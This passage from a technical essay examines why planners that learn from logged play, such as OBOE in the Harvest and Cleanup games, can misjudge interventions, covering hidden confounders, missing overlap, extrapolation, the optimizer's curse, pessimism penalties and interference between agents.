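Yet OBOE did well at moving players. On the three tasks of this type, the relational model's effectiveness was 137%, 92% and 96% (calculated from the average effects). These scores were measured in actual play after each change, so they already include any harm from the players' memory. Memory evidently did little harm to the choice of interventions in these tasks, although the predicted effects may still have been the wrong size. OBOE did much worse at adding walls, but in those tasks the planner also created layouts that were missing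 from the logs, and no experiment separates this cause from memory. Repeating the work with players that have no memory would separate the two.

### When the logs look Markov and still mislead

If players remember earlier events, earlier states usually help to predict their returns even when the current state is known, and a planner can check its logs for this. But even if earlier states don't improve the prediction, it may still differ from the effect of acting, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with the example of a shop.

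Each day the shop's stock is either full or empty, and the manager either orders goods or does not. A hidden condition determines which decision pays. Under the example's invented equations, on 90% of days it pays to order when the stock is full and not when it is empty, and on the other days the reverse is true. The hidden condition also influences the manager, who always makes the wrong decision. The shop makes a profit only when a swing in prices, which happens on 10% of days, reverses the result.

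| | Average profit in the logs | Average profit if the decision ignores the hidden condition |
|---|---|---|
| Order when full, do not order when empty | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Order when empty, do not order when full | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The 0.82 is the chance of a right decision at normal prices plus the chance of a wrong one during a price swing, or 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. So a machine that applied the rule in the first row would earn about eight times as much as the manager. But the logged profits would look the same in a second shop, where profit is pure luck and comes on 10% of days whatever anyone does. Replacing the manager there would gain nothing, and the planner cannot use logged profits, however many there are, to tell which shop this is.

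The logs of the first shop have the Markov property. The hidden condition varies at random from day to day, so yesterday's records do not improve a prediction made from today's stock and decision. This is consistent with Kramár and colleagues, because "Markov" has two meanings here. Bareinboim and colleagues use it to mean that the past adds nothing to the present record when one predicts the future. The first premise of the argument also requires that nothing unrecorded influences both the present record and the future. The shop does not meet that requirement, because the hidden condition affects both the decision and the profit. If the logs included the condition, predictions from them would be correct.

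Bareinboim and colleagues call the missing assumption "no unmeasured confounder". It has two parts:

- The analysis takes in every recorded variable that influenced the decision.
- The unrecorded influences on the decision are independent of the unrecorded influences on everything else.

The second part concerns variables that nobody recorded, so a planner has to justify it using knowledge of how the records were produced. Standard methods for evaluating one policy from the logs of another also rely on this part. Bareinboim and colleagues tried two of them on their clinic example, where treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and both estimated a recovery rate of 0%. The two methods were inverse propensity weighting, which gives a recorded case more weight the less likely its treatment was, and dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision.

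### The same fault in learned world models

Many agents plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of their actions. To save computation, some of these models predict the reward directly from the starting point and the planned actions, without predicting what the agent will see along the way. In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) showed that such a model can be badly wrong about actions the agent has taken many times.

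In their example, an agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. An agent that hugged whatever it met would get 0.25 on average. But suppose the model learns from an agent that nearly always hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. Almost every recorded hug earned 1, so the model predicts a reward close to 1 for visiting the forest and hugging. An agent that plans with this model will therefore choose the forest over staying at home for a reward of 0.6, even though the best policy in the forest earns only 0.5 on average.

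The bear is a hidden common cause of the hug and the reward, because the agent saw it but the model had no data on it. The same holds for any other information that a policy uses and the model lacks. Rezende and colleagues also worked out what the model would learn from each of 500 randomly generated policies, and found that better policies made the model more over-optimistic. This matters when planning from the logs of well-trained agents, because their actions depend closely on what they perceive.

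Their remedy is to record a variable that lies between what the agent perceives and what it does, such as the action it intended to take before random exploration sometimes replaced it with another. The model learns how often each intention occurs and what each action leads to under each intention. For example, it can learn the effect of hugging a grizzly from cases in which an agent that met one intended to run but hugged it because of random exploration.

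With this correction, planning led the agent to stay at home. In a three-dimensional maze where food appeared on a random side, the corrected model predicted food about half the time, which was the right rate, while the uncorrected model predicted it too often. In a small version of Pac-Man, agents that planned with the uncorrected model collected visibly less reward.

Rezende and colleagues point out that the correction covers changes of policy but not other interventions in the environment. Adding a wall is one of those other interventions. The players' memories keep affecting their actions long after the wall goes up, and what a player intended at that moment reveals only a little of what it remembers.

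### Games that experiments cannot tell apart

With several agents, a hidden cause can also prevent the planner from knowing what will happen if the planner leaves them alone. *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the police repeatedly arrest two friends and question them separately. Each friend either stays silent or betrays the other. The payoffs depend on these choices and on hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence. Neither friend knows the circumstances, but each has a gut feeling that depends on them. The gut feelings are always right in game 1 and always wrong in game 2.

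| Average payoff to each friend | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow their gut feelings | 0 | −2.4 |
| Both always betray | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Both do the opposite of what they feel | −2.4 | 0 |

If an experimenter dictates the choices in advance, they no longer depend on the circumstances, and any given choices yield the same payoffs in both games. Suppose a planner makes both friends always betray, which is the equilibrium if they ignore their feelings. This raises each friend's payoff by 0.5 in game 2 and lowers it by 1.9 in game 1. To know whether the intervention would raise or lower payoffs, the planner needs logs of ordinary play, because the results of interventions are not enough to predict it. This is the reverse of the shop example, where logs were not enough to predict the result of an intervention.

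Maiti and Bareinboim prove that such a pair can be built from any Markov game in which at least one player has two or more actions, and that the difference in payoffs can be arbitrarily large. The proof doesn't show how common such pairs are. They are a greater concern with people, who act on impressions nobody can log, than with trained programs whose inputs a researcher can save in full.

### What the remedies cost

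The obvious remedy is to record more. Researchers can log a recurrent network's memory, which is a list of numbers. Logging the full history of the episode would also work, because the network computes these numbers from what the agent has seen and done. With human players, researchers have to use the history because they can't read the players' memory. In the orchard example, a predictor given $h$ as an input would predict the same return with and without the wall, so the planner would correctly expect no gain.

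Recording the history removes a hidden cause but worsens overlap. The planner must combine a history without a wall with a present state that has one. Walls in Harvest never appear partway through an ordinary episode, so the logs contain no such combination and the predictor has to extrapolate.

Extra variables also require more data. Maiti and Bareinboim's learning algorithm takes into account every player's gut feeling, which the players reveal after each step. To guarantee a good result, it needs more episodes than an ordinary Markov game does, by a factor of the square of the number of joint actions. Five players with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so the factor is about a million. Fewer episodes may be enough in practice, but the proof requires this many.

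A planner can often predict the effect of an action without recording the hidden cause. Galles and Pearl (1995), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, imagine a newcomer who watches an expert run a production plant and must then take over. The newcomer knows which dials the expert consults but cannot read all of them. Galles and Pearl show how to decide, from a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, whether the recorded variables are enough to predict an action's effect.

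The main thing to look for is a back-door path, a connection between the action $x$ and the outcome $y$ that starts with an arrow into $x$ and so runs through the causes of the action. If recorded variables $z$ block every such path, and the action does not affect them, then

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

In one example of back-door adjustment, the season influences both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, and both of these wet the pavement. Even without a record of the season, we can find the sprinkler's effect by comparing days with the same rainfall and then averaging over how often it rains. Similarly, if wardens open a partition whenever they expect a crowd, we might be able to find the partition's effect by adjusting for the actual size of the crowd.

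Adjustment requires a correct diagram, and a missing arrow can invalidate the result. It also requires that every action occur in the logs alongside every value of $z$. The clinic's logs would not meet this requirement even if they included patients' ages, because the physicians never gave treatment 0 to anyone younger than 0.8. Those logs would show only that treatment 0 fails in older patients.

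An instrument is a variable that shifts the action at random and has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose the partition's motor sometimes jams, for reasons unrelated to the crowd. When the motor works, the partition is open on 70% of evenings and the building empties in 10 minutes on average. When it jams, the wardens sometimes force the partition open by hand, so it is open on 20% of evenings, and the building empties in 11 minutes on average. The partition is therefore open 50 percentage points more often when the motor works, and the building empties one minute faster, so opening the partition saves 1 / 0.5 = 2 minutes.

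That calculation assumes that opening the partition saves the same time every evening. If it does not, the 2 minutes apply at best to the evenings when the motor determined whether the partition was open, and the planner may care about different evenings. Useful instruments are also rare, and a weak one gives unstable estimates. If a jam changed the share of evenings with an open partition by only 2 percentage points, the planner would divide by 0.02, which multiplies any error in the average times by 50.

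A planner with no suitable variable can still compute bounds, a range that must contain the true effect. In the clinic, 20% of patients received treatment 0 and none of them recovered. If everyone had received it, anywhere from none to all of the other 80% might have recovered, so its recovery rate lies between 0% and 80%. Treatment 1 went to 80% of patients, and those who recovered make up 30% of all patients, so its rate lies between 30% and 50%. The ranges overlap, so the clinic still cannot tell which treatment is better. When the planner assumes nothing about the hidden variable, the ranges for any two options overlap, so these bounds alone can never show which option is better.

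They become useful once the planner can put an upper bound on how much the hidden variable matters. If it has good reason to think that nothing the players remember changes their average later return by more than 2 apples, the prediction for a changed state is off by at most 2. A predicted gain of 6 then means a real gain of at least 4. In the orchard example, the memory changes the return by 10 apples, so a predicted gain of 6 doesn't guarantee any real gain.

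## Changes the logs do not contain, and the risk of picking the best prediction

Even if the recorded state were complete, the planner could learn the effect of a change from its logs only if they contained situations like the one the change creates. This condition is overlap. If $s'_a(s)$ is the state that intervention $a$ makes out of state $s$, overlap requires

$$P_{\text{logs}}\big(s'_a(s)\big) > 0$$

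for every state in which the planner may have to decide and every option it considers. Exact states hardly ever recur, so in practice the logs need enough states that resemble the edited one in whatever affects later rewards.

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) distinguishes structural from practical violations of overlap. In a structural violation, the process behind the logs can never produce the situation in question, so the effect is not identified, however long the recording. In a practical violation, the situation can occur but rarely does. The effect is identified, but estimates vary widely from sample to sample, and more data would help.

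### Beyond the recorded cases

A model can make a prediction for any state, including states unlike anything in the logs. Suppose the logs show rooms with 0, 1 or 2 openings, whose average harvests are 100, 110 and 120 apples, and the planner is considering 4 openings. If $g$ is the number of openings, the straight line $100 + 10g$ fits these averages exactly. The curve $100 + 10g - 2g(g-1)(g-2)$ does too, because its last term is zero when $g$ is 0, 1 or 2.

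| Openings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 |
| Curve | 100 | 110 | 120 | 92 |

A planner would make the 4 openings if it used the straight line, but would leave the room alone if it used the curve. A million more recordings of rooms with up to 2 openings would not show whether the line or the curve is right.

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) proves a general version of this. If two models agree at the centre of the data, and their predictions change by at most $L_1$ and $L_2$ per unit of distance, then at distance $d$ from the centre their predictions can differ by up to $(L_1 + L_2)d$. The usual confidence intervals do not reflect this possible difference, because they are computed on the assumption that the model's form is correct. Choosing the model more carefully does not help either, because there are no data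 at that distance to test the models against.

Extrapolation can still succeed if the model happens to have the right form. In the simulations in *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025), extrapolation was highly accurate when the true relationship was linear and unreliable when the model had the wrong form.

A neural network's design shapes its predictions, even though nobody writes down their form as a formula. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of multi-layer perceptrons with ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero, approach straight lines far from the training data. It also hypothesizes that a network extrapolates well when its architecture and inputs already contain the right kinds of non-linearity. If so, two networks that predict ordinary play equally well may make quite different predictions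 for a new wall.

### Removed walls and free-standing walls

The Harvest maps provide a test of this because some of the planner's changes produce familiar layouts and others do not. The training maps include rooms with holes in their walls and rooms with no walls, so a map with a piece of wall missing looks much like maps the predictor has trained on. But as Kramár and colleagues point out, no training map contains a freestanding wall in open space.

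Overlap is imperfect even for removed walls. In a wall with holes, each square is missing with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so a particular gap of three squares occurs with probability 0.001 and a particular gap of six with probability 0.000001. The training data has about 200,000 episodes with four rooms each, and by the map generator's rules about 112,000 of these rooms have a wall with holes. We should expect a particular three-square gap in about 112 of them and a particular six-square gap in none. The planner could remove long stretches of wall, so it sometimes had to generalize from shorter gaps or from rooms without walls.

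Adding a wall is a more drastic change. The program that proposed new walls chose an open stretch of the map and filled two thirds of it on average. The relational model receives each square's position and a label such as "wall" or "apple". If the generator never puts a wall on a particular square, the network has trained on that position and on the "wall" label, but never on the two together.

### OBOE's results by type of change

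Overall effectiveness was 56%, but it varied widely between types of change. The table gives the average for each type, calculated from the effects that Kramár and colleagues report.

| Change | Tasks | MLP | CNN | Relational | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup: move players or waste | 4 | 59% | 120% | 99% | 93% |
| Harvest: remove a wall | 3 | 69% | 39% | 77% | 62% |
| Harvest: add a wall | 4 | 8% | 8% | 28% | 15% |

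One would expect this order if overlap were what mattered. Cleanup has a single fixed map, and its players can walk to many of the places where the planner might put them. The Harvest training maps contain areas similar to those left by removing walls, but nothing similar to free-standing walls.

The high scores in Cleanup have other possible explanations. Cleanup is a different game, and the planner acts at step 325 instead of step 30. By then it has data on what each player collected in the first third of the episode, and less of the episode is left to predict.

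The size of the effects might explain the gap between removing and adding walls. The game and the timing can't, because both changes happen at step 30 of Harvest. When the goal was to raise the total return, the simulation planner beat a random choice by 72.7 apples when adding walls but by only 24.9 when removing them. The simulation planner is harder to match when the options differ by a lot, because four runs of each are then enough to find a good one. It makes more mistakes when the differences are small, which makes OBOE's score look better.

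That can't be the whole explanation, because OBOE also gained fewer apples by adding walls than by removing them. The relational model beat a random choice by 14.9 apples when adding walls and by 31.5 when removing them, although there was more to gain from adding them.

The pattern does not hold for every goal. Averaged over the three networks, removing walls had an effectiveness of 106% at raising the total return and 79% at lowering the Gini index, compared with 11% and 8% for adding walls. At raising the Gini index, effectiveness was about 0% for removing walls and 19% for adding them. The results fit the overlap explanation, but with so few tasks they do not prove it. Kramár and colleagues did not try a direct test, which would be to put free-standing walls in some of the training maps and measure whether the planner then gets better at adding walls.

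### Why an accurate predictor can choose badly

The CNN had the smallest error on ordinary play in both games, but the relational model chose better interventions on average. In Cleanup, where the map was fixed, the three networks ranked the same on accuracy as on the quality of their choices. In Harvest, where the planner changed the walls, the CNN made the worst choices, with an average effectiveness of 21%, against 34% for the MLP and 49% for the relational model. Accuracy in ordinary play was therefore a much better guide to the quality of choices in Cleanup than in Harvest, though three networks are too few for a firm conclusion.

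Missing overlap is one reason for this, because a validation set drawn from ordinary play has no free-standing walls either. But accuracy can mislead even when overlap is good. Let $e_a$ be the error in the predicted total return for option $a$, and let $\bar e$ be the average error over all $K$ options. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_a e_a^2 = \bar e^{\,2} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_a (e_a - \bar e)^2$$

The term $\bar e^{\,2}$ comes from error that all the options share. Only errors that differ between options can change their ranking by total return, and these may be a small part of the total error.

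In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the error for learned world models in four simulated control tasks. They took 256 starting points per task and 300 possible action sequences from each, and compared the models' predictions with the actual outcomes. The shared error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In 6 of the 16 combinations, correcting the differences between options improved the ranking more than correcting the shared error did, even though it left more total error.

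In an experiment with another model, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. This can happen because these models score an option by its squared distance from a goal, so shifting all the predicted outcomes by the same amount can change which ones are closer to the goal. The same can happen with the Gini index, which is not a simple sum of the returns.

A model's errors also matter more in some parts of the state than in others. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal while irrelevant objects move around. Planning succeeded 97% of the time with a model that was wrong only about irrelevant features, but 37% of the time with a model that had almost the same total error, mostly about things like the positions of the agent and the key.

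Wang and colleagues knew which features mattered because they designed the world. Their method did not work well when they estimated which features mattered from a learned model. The planner in Harvest has the same difficulty, because it would have to identify which errors affect the choice of a wall before it could measure those errors separately.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a model can predict slightly better and still lead to much worse control. They took a model that a controller used to balance a pole on a cart and adjusted the model's last layer to make the controller fail. The average reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's fit to its validation data improved slightly.

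### The best-looking option is probably overrated

Choosing the option with the best prediction introduces a further error. Suppose 16 options are equally good and their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest prediction is then the one with the largest positive error, so it is too high on average even though each prediction is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the chosen option's outcome can fall substantially short of its prediction.

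A formula given by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximates the average overestimate for $n$ options:

$$\big(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4\,\sigma$$

This is $1.77\sigma$ for the 16 options in Harvest and $2.12\sigma$ for the 36 ways of moving players in Cleanup. If $\sigma$ were 20 apples, a planner with 16 worthless options would, on average, predict a gain of about 35 apples from the best-looking one.

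The overestimate is smaller if the errors are correlated, as they probably are when one network makes all the predictions. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the overestimate is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. It is also smaller when some options really are much better than others, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their original simulation results.

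If all the options are equally good, the only harm in choosing an overrated one is that the result falls short of the prediction. The mistake becomes serious when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose removing a certain wall would gain 30 apples, and the planner's prediction for it is typically off by 5. Suppose also that 15 possible new walls would gain nothing, and the predictions for them are typically off by 30 because the logs contain no such walls. The highest of those 15 predictions will average about 52 apples, so the planner will usually build a useless wall. The worse the overlap, the more likely an option is to look best by mistake.

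Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which moves each prediction towards what the planner would have expected beforehand, and moves unreliable predictions further. If the planner expects the true gains to be spread around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, it multiplies each predicted gain by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the typical error for option $a$. With $\tau$ = 20, the 52 apples for the new wall become 16 and the 30 for the removed wall become 28, so the planner now makes the right choice. To apply the correction, though, it has to know that its predictions for new walls are off by 30, and logs without such walls do not tell it that.

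### How OBOE can beat a perfect simulator

All eight of the scores on which OBOE beat the simulation planner are for tasks in Cleanup or for removing walls.

The explanation lies in the two sources of error in any estimate:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the average error over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and variance measures how much the estimate changes between repetitions. The simulator has no bias, but the simulation planner ran it only four times per option, and chance strongly affects how an episode goes, so the planner's estimates have high variance. OBOE's predictor is biased for unfamiliar states, but it has learned from about 200,000 episodes, so luck in any one of them hardly affects its predictions.

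Suppose that removing wall A yields 20 more apples on average than removing wall B, and that the total return varies between runs of the same option with a standard deviation of 60. The average of four runs then has a standard deviation of 60/√4 = 30, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 42. The simulation planner will choose to remove wall B about 32% of the time. A predictor that consistently overestimates the return from removing wall B by 10 apples will choose to remove wall A every time.

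If the predictor overrates wall B by 25 apples instead, it will choose the wrong wall every time. With 36 runs per option, the simulation planner's chance of choosing wrongly would fall to about 8%, but more logs of the same kind would not remove the predictor's bias. We should therefore expect OBOE to do better than a simulator with few runs per option where overlap is good, and worse where overlap is poor. The scores roughly fit this pattern.

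### Average returns can hide inequality

OBOE has another source of bias when the metric is the Gini index, and this one would remain even with perfect overlap. The predictor estimates each player's average return, and the planner computes the index from these averages, but the result generally differs from the average index.

Suppose one intervention gives two players either (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability. Every episode then has a Gini index of 0.5, but the predicted returns are (5, 5), which have an index of 0. The planner would therefore choose this intervention over one that always gives (6, 4), with an index of 0.1, even though the first intervention leaves one player with nothing in every episode.

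When the total is the same in every episode, this error always makes the group look more equal than it will be. When the total varies, the error can instead make the group look less equal. For example, if two players receive either (5, 5) or (0, 90) with equal probability, the average index is 0.25, but the index of their average returns, 2.5 and 47.5, is 0.45. The sum of the returns has no such bias, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

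Kramár and colleagues disregard this bias, but it could be large. Suppose that five players in Harvest each have a predicted return of 117, the average there, and that their actual returns are independent and normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 35, the CNN's typical error. The predicted index is 0, but the average index would be about 0.135, much more than the 0.0219 by which the simulation planner lowered the index when adding walls. If the bias is the same for every option, it does not affect the choice. It can mislead the planner when returns vary more randomly under one option than another, because the planner ignores the inequality this variation creates.

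Researchers disagree about which quantity a planner should aim for. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, score each episode and then average the scores, to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for averaging the returns first and then scoring them. Averaging first may suit players who meet repeatedly, because a player who loses in one episode can win in a later one, but it is a poor measure for an evacuation, which people go through only once.

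A planner whose goal is defined on each episode can train a network to predict the whole episode's Gini index directly. Training on squared error makes the output an estimate of the average index, which is the quantity the planner needs. The drawbacks are that each metric needs its own network and that each recorded state supplies one training target instead of five.

Alternatively, the network could predict many possible sets of returns for all the players, and the planner could compute the index for each set and average the results. The network has to predict the players' returns jointly, because if it learned only that each player has an even chance of 0 or 10, it would include outcomes such as (10, 10), which never happen. These methods are not yet well developed, since, according to *FairDICE* (2025), researchers have done little work on optimising nonlinear goals directly from fixed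 logs.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Predicting the metric directly does nothing about poor overlap. The usual answer to that comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn a policy from fixed logs without further experiments. Its main principle is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from each prediction according to how uncertain it is. For a metric it wants to raise, the planner chooses

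$$\hat a = \arg\max_a\ \big[\hat Q(s,a) - u(s,a)\big]$$

where $u(s,a)$ is a margin that the prediction error should not exceed. In the example with the 15 new walls, take the margin to be twice the typical error. The removed wall then scores 30 − 10 = 20 and the best-looking new wall 52 − 60 = −8, so the planner removes the wall.

If the margins really do cover the errors, there is a guarantee. Let $Q$ be the true value of an option and $a^*$ the best option. Then

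$$Q(\hat a) \ \ge\ \hat Q(\hat a) - u(\hat a) \ \ge\ \hat Q(a^*) - u(a^*) \ \ge\ Q(a^*) - 2u(a^*)$$

The outer steps hold because no prediction is off by more than its margin, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the best penalised prediction. The planner therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best option, however unreliable the other predictions are. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) expresses this as a weaker requirement on the logs. With pessimism, they need to cover well only the good option that the planner hopes to match, instead of every option.

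The drawback, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, is that the planner passes over good options that the logs cover poorly. For options outside the logs, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the penalty to the whole range of possible values, because a smaller penalty might not cover the error. With such a penalty, the planner would never build a free-standing wall. In Harvest, this would rule out the changes with the most potential to raise the total return. But OBOE would have lost little, because it gained more by removing walls than by adding them.

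A smaller penalty requires an estimate of the uncertainty, which is hard to get right, as *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. A common approach is to train an ensemble, several networks that start from different random values, and use the spread of their predictions as the margin. The planner has good reason to distrust a prediction about a new wall if the networks disagree, but they may agree only because they have the same design and extrapolate in the same way. By King and Zeng's argument, agreement between models is not evidence that they are right where there are no data to test them on. An ensemble of different designs might disagree more often, but all of its predictions could still be wrong.

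### Trying out the chosen option

The planner can also test its chosen change before relying on it. It could make the change in a random half of new episodes and compare the results with those from the other half, left unchanged. This requires trials of only that one option. Because the planner made its choice before it had these data, the comparison avoids the overestimate that comes from picking the best prediction.

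Testing the choice with another model is a poor substitute. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveyed 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from decisions based on data. All but two had estimated the gains with a model. The paper then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no method could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard method, which uses models both to choose the assignments and to evaluate them, still produced estimated gains of around 60%.

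Bastani and colleagues show that choosing an option with a model trained on half of the data and evaluating it with a model trained on the other half is not enough to avoid this, even if both models are accurate on new cases from the same source. Models of the same type tend to make the same mistakes where data are scarce, so the evaluation repeats the errors that made the option look good. Bastani and colleagues prefer to reweight recorded cases in which somebody happened to make the recommended decision, but a planner whose logs contain no interventions has no such cases.

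The number of episodes needed depends on the size of the gain relative to the ordinary variation between episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the planner needs about $16(\sigma/\delta)^2$ episodes in each half, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the total return. If $\sigma$ were 100, confirming a gain of 44 would take about 83 episodes in each half, and confirming a gain of 13 would take about 950.

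A planner that can run only a small trial might therefore prefer a change whose benefit the trial could confirm over one with a slightly higher but less certain predicted benefit. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) develops a method for making this trade-off. A trial also has to be possible. A town could try a new layout in some of its schools and compare them with the rest, but the owner of a single building can compare it only with its own past.

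## Learning from past interventions when agents affect one another

Interference occurs when an intervention on one agent changes the outcomes of others. A town that tries a new layout in some of its schools can use the other schools for comparison only if the change does not affect them, which is plausible for a layout. But if the town gave some schools money for evening clubs, pupils from elsewhere in the town might move there, so the town could no longer use the other schools to learn what happens without the money.

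Logs of past interventions would supply the data OBOE lacked if agents did not affect one another. A ride-hailing company that has offered discounts in some districts can use its records of them to learn what a discount does, rather than guess from ordinary trading. But because a discount in one district can affect others, the company has to work out what the recorded discounts did to every district, including those that had none.

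### A subsidy that moves customers

Two stalls sell lunch in the same square. A subsidy lets a stall lower its prices. This attracts a few people who would otherwise have brought sandwiches, but most of the stall's new customers come from the other stall.

| Subsidised | Customers at A | Customers at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A only | 70 | 34 | 104 |
| B only | 34 | 70 | 104 |
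| Both | 54 | 54 | 108 |

Suppose that a coin toss decided each recorded day which of the two stalls got the subsidy, and that the subsidised stall always served 36 more customers than the other. A planner that compares subsidised stalls with unsubsidised ones will predict that each stall gains 36 customers if both get the subsidy, but the true gain is 4. A subsidy brings a stall 20 customers, and its rival loses 16. The comparison adds that loss to the gain, but when both stalls are subsidised it should be subtracted. The coin toss does not prevent this error, because it does not affect where the customers come from.

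The error goes the other way when treatment benefits the untreated. Vaccinating some people also protects those around them, so comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people makes the vaccine look less useful than it is.

### The bias in Douyin's experiments

Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had 600 million daily users in early 2021. It wanted to know whether high-definition livestreams would make viewers stay longer. Creators decide whether to use the feature, so the platform could randomise creators but not viewers. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that creators compete for the same viewers' time, which Douyin's usual analysis ignored.

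In their example, a viewer has 30 minutes to spend, watches an ordinary video for 15 minutes and a high-definition one for 20, and leaves when the time is up. The feature has no effect on the length of the visit, which is always 30 minutes. Now suppose that each video is in high definition with probability one half. The first video gets 20 minutes if it is in high definition and 15 if it is not, and later videos only fill the time that remains. The usual comparison therefore shows a gain of 5 minutes. (The paper prints 2.5, but its formula gives 5.)

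Farias and colleagues show that the bias and the true effect both shrink in proportion to $\delta$, the most that the treatment can alter the probabilities of the viewer's next state. A smaller change therefore leaves the bias just as large relative to the effect. In their realistic experiments, the bias was at least nine times the size of the effect.

Their correction credits each video with all the time the viewer spends on the platform from that video onward:

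$$\widehat{\text{effect}} = \sum_{t} 2\,\big(\mathbb{1}[a_t = 1] - \mathbb{1}[a_t = 0]\big)\sum_{u \ge t} r_u$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 if video $t$ has the treatment and 0 if not, and $r_u$ is the time spent on video $u$. The factor of 2 accounts for each video having the treatment half the time. In the example, 30 minutes remain at the first video whether or not it has the treatment, so the estimated effect is 0. The calculation doesn't require the viewer's state, such as mood or battery level, which the platform could not observe.

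Some bias remains because the rest of the visit still mixes treated and untreated videos. This bias is at most $T^3 r_{\max}\,\delta^2$, where $T$ is an upper bound on the expected number of videos in a visit and $r_{\max}$ is the longest time spent on one. Halving $\delta$ quarters this bound, but the bound can still be too loose to be useful. With $T$ = 20, at most a minute per video and $\delta$ = 0.05, it is 20 minutes, as long as a whole visit.

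The better evidence comes from a large simulator modelled on Douyin's platform, in which the correction reduced average squared error by 99% compared with the best existing alternative. A platform can also reduce interference by changing the experiment, for example by giving the treatment to everyone in some periods and no one in others, but such designs are often too expensive or too hard to implement.

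### How many cases there are

With ten regions, each treated or not, there are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 joint treatments, and a region's outcome could differ under each. If the outcome depends only on the region's own treatment and the number of other regions treated (0 to 9), there are only 2 × 10 = 20 cases.

A rule that reduces the treatments of others to a summary like this is an exposure mapping. Let $g_i$ be the mapping for region $i$, let $z_i$ be its own treatment, and let $z_{-i}$ and $z'_{-i}$ be two possible sets of treatments for the others. The assumption is that

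$$Y_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = Y_i(z_i, z'_{-i}) \quad \text{whenever} \quad g_i(z_{-i}) = g_i(z'_{-i})$$

Del Prete, Forastiere and Leone Sciabolazza (2020), in *Causal Inference on Networks under Continuous Treatment Interference*, credit the idea to Aronow and Samii but use their own mapping, which sums the treatments of an agent's neighbours, weighted by the strength of each neighbour's link to the agent. They applied it to agricultural policies, which also affect a country's trading partners, and concluded that ignoring interference can make such policies look less effective than they are.

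The mapping has to be right. A simple count is right only if subsidising the region next door has the same effect as subsidising one at the other end of the country. With the weighted sum, the planner needs to know the strength of every link, and agents without a direct link must have no effect. Del Prete and colleagues must also assume that, among agents with the same recorded characteristics, no hidden factor affects both the outcome and either the agent's own treatment or its neighbours' treatments. A government would violate this assumption if it subsidised the neighbours of a declining region for unrecorded reasons, even if it treated the region itself at random.

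Counting doesn't help with every policy. If coin tosses decided the treatments, exactly five of a region's nine neighbours were treated on about a quarter of the recorded days, which provides plenty of data on that case. But all ten regions were treated on only about one day in 1,024, with or without the mapping. A planner who wants to subsidise every region therefore still lacks overlap, and has to assume something about how the outcome changes with the count.

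### Reweighting the records of an old policy

Off-policy evaluation is the task of estimating how well a new policy would do from data produced under an old one. "Policy" here means the planner's rule for deciding whom to treat. The classic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to recorded decisions that the new policy would make more often than the old one did. If the old policy decided on each of $m$ agents independently, the estimate from $n$ records is

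$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{ik}\mid x_{ik})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{ik}\mid x_{ik})}\right]Y_k$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the recorded situation of agent $i$ in record $k$, $a_{ik}$ is the treatment it received, and $Y_k$ is the group outcome. The estimate is correct on average if there is no hidden common cause and there is overlap for every combination of treatments that the new policy might choose.

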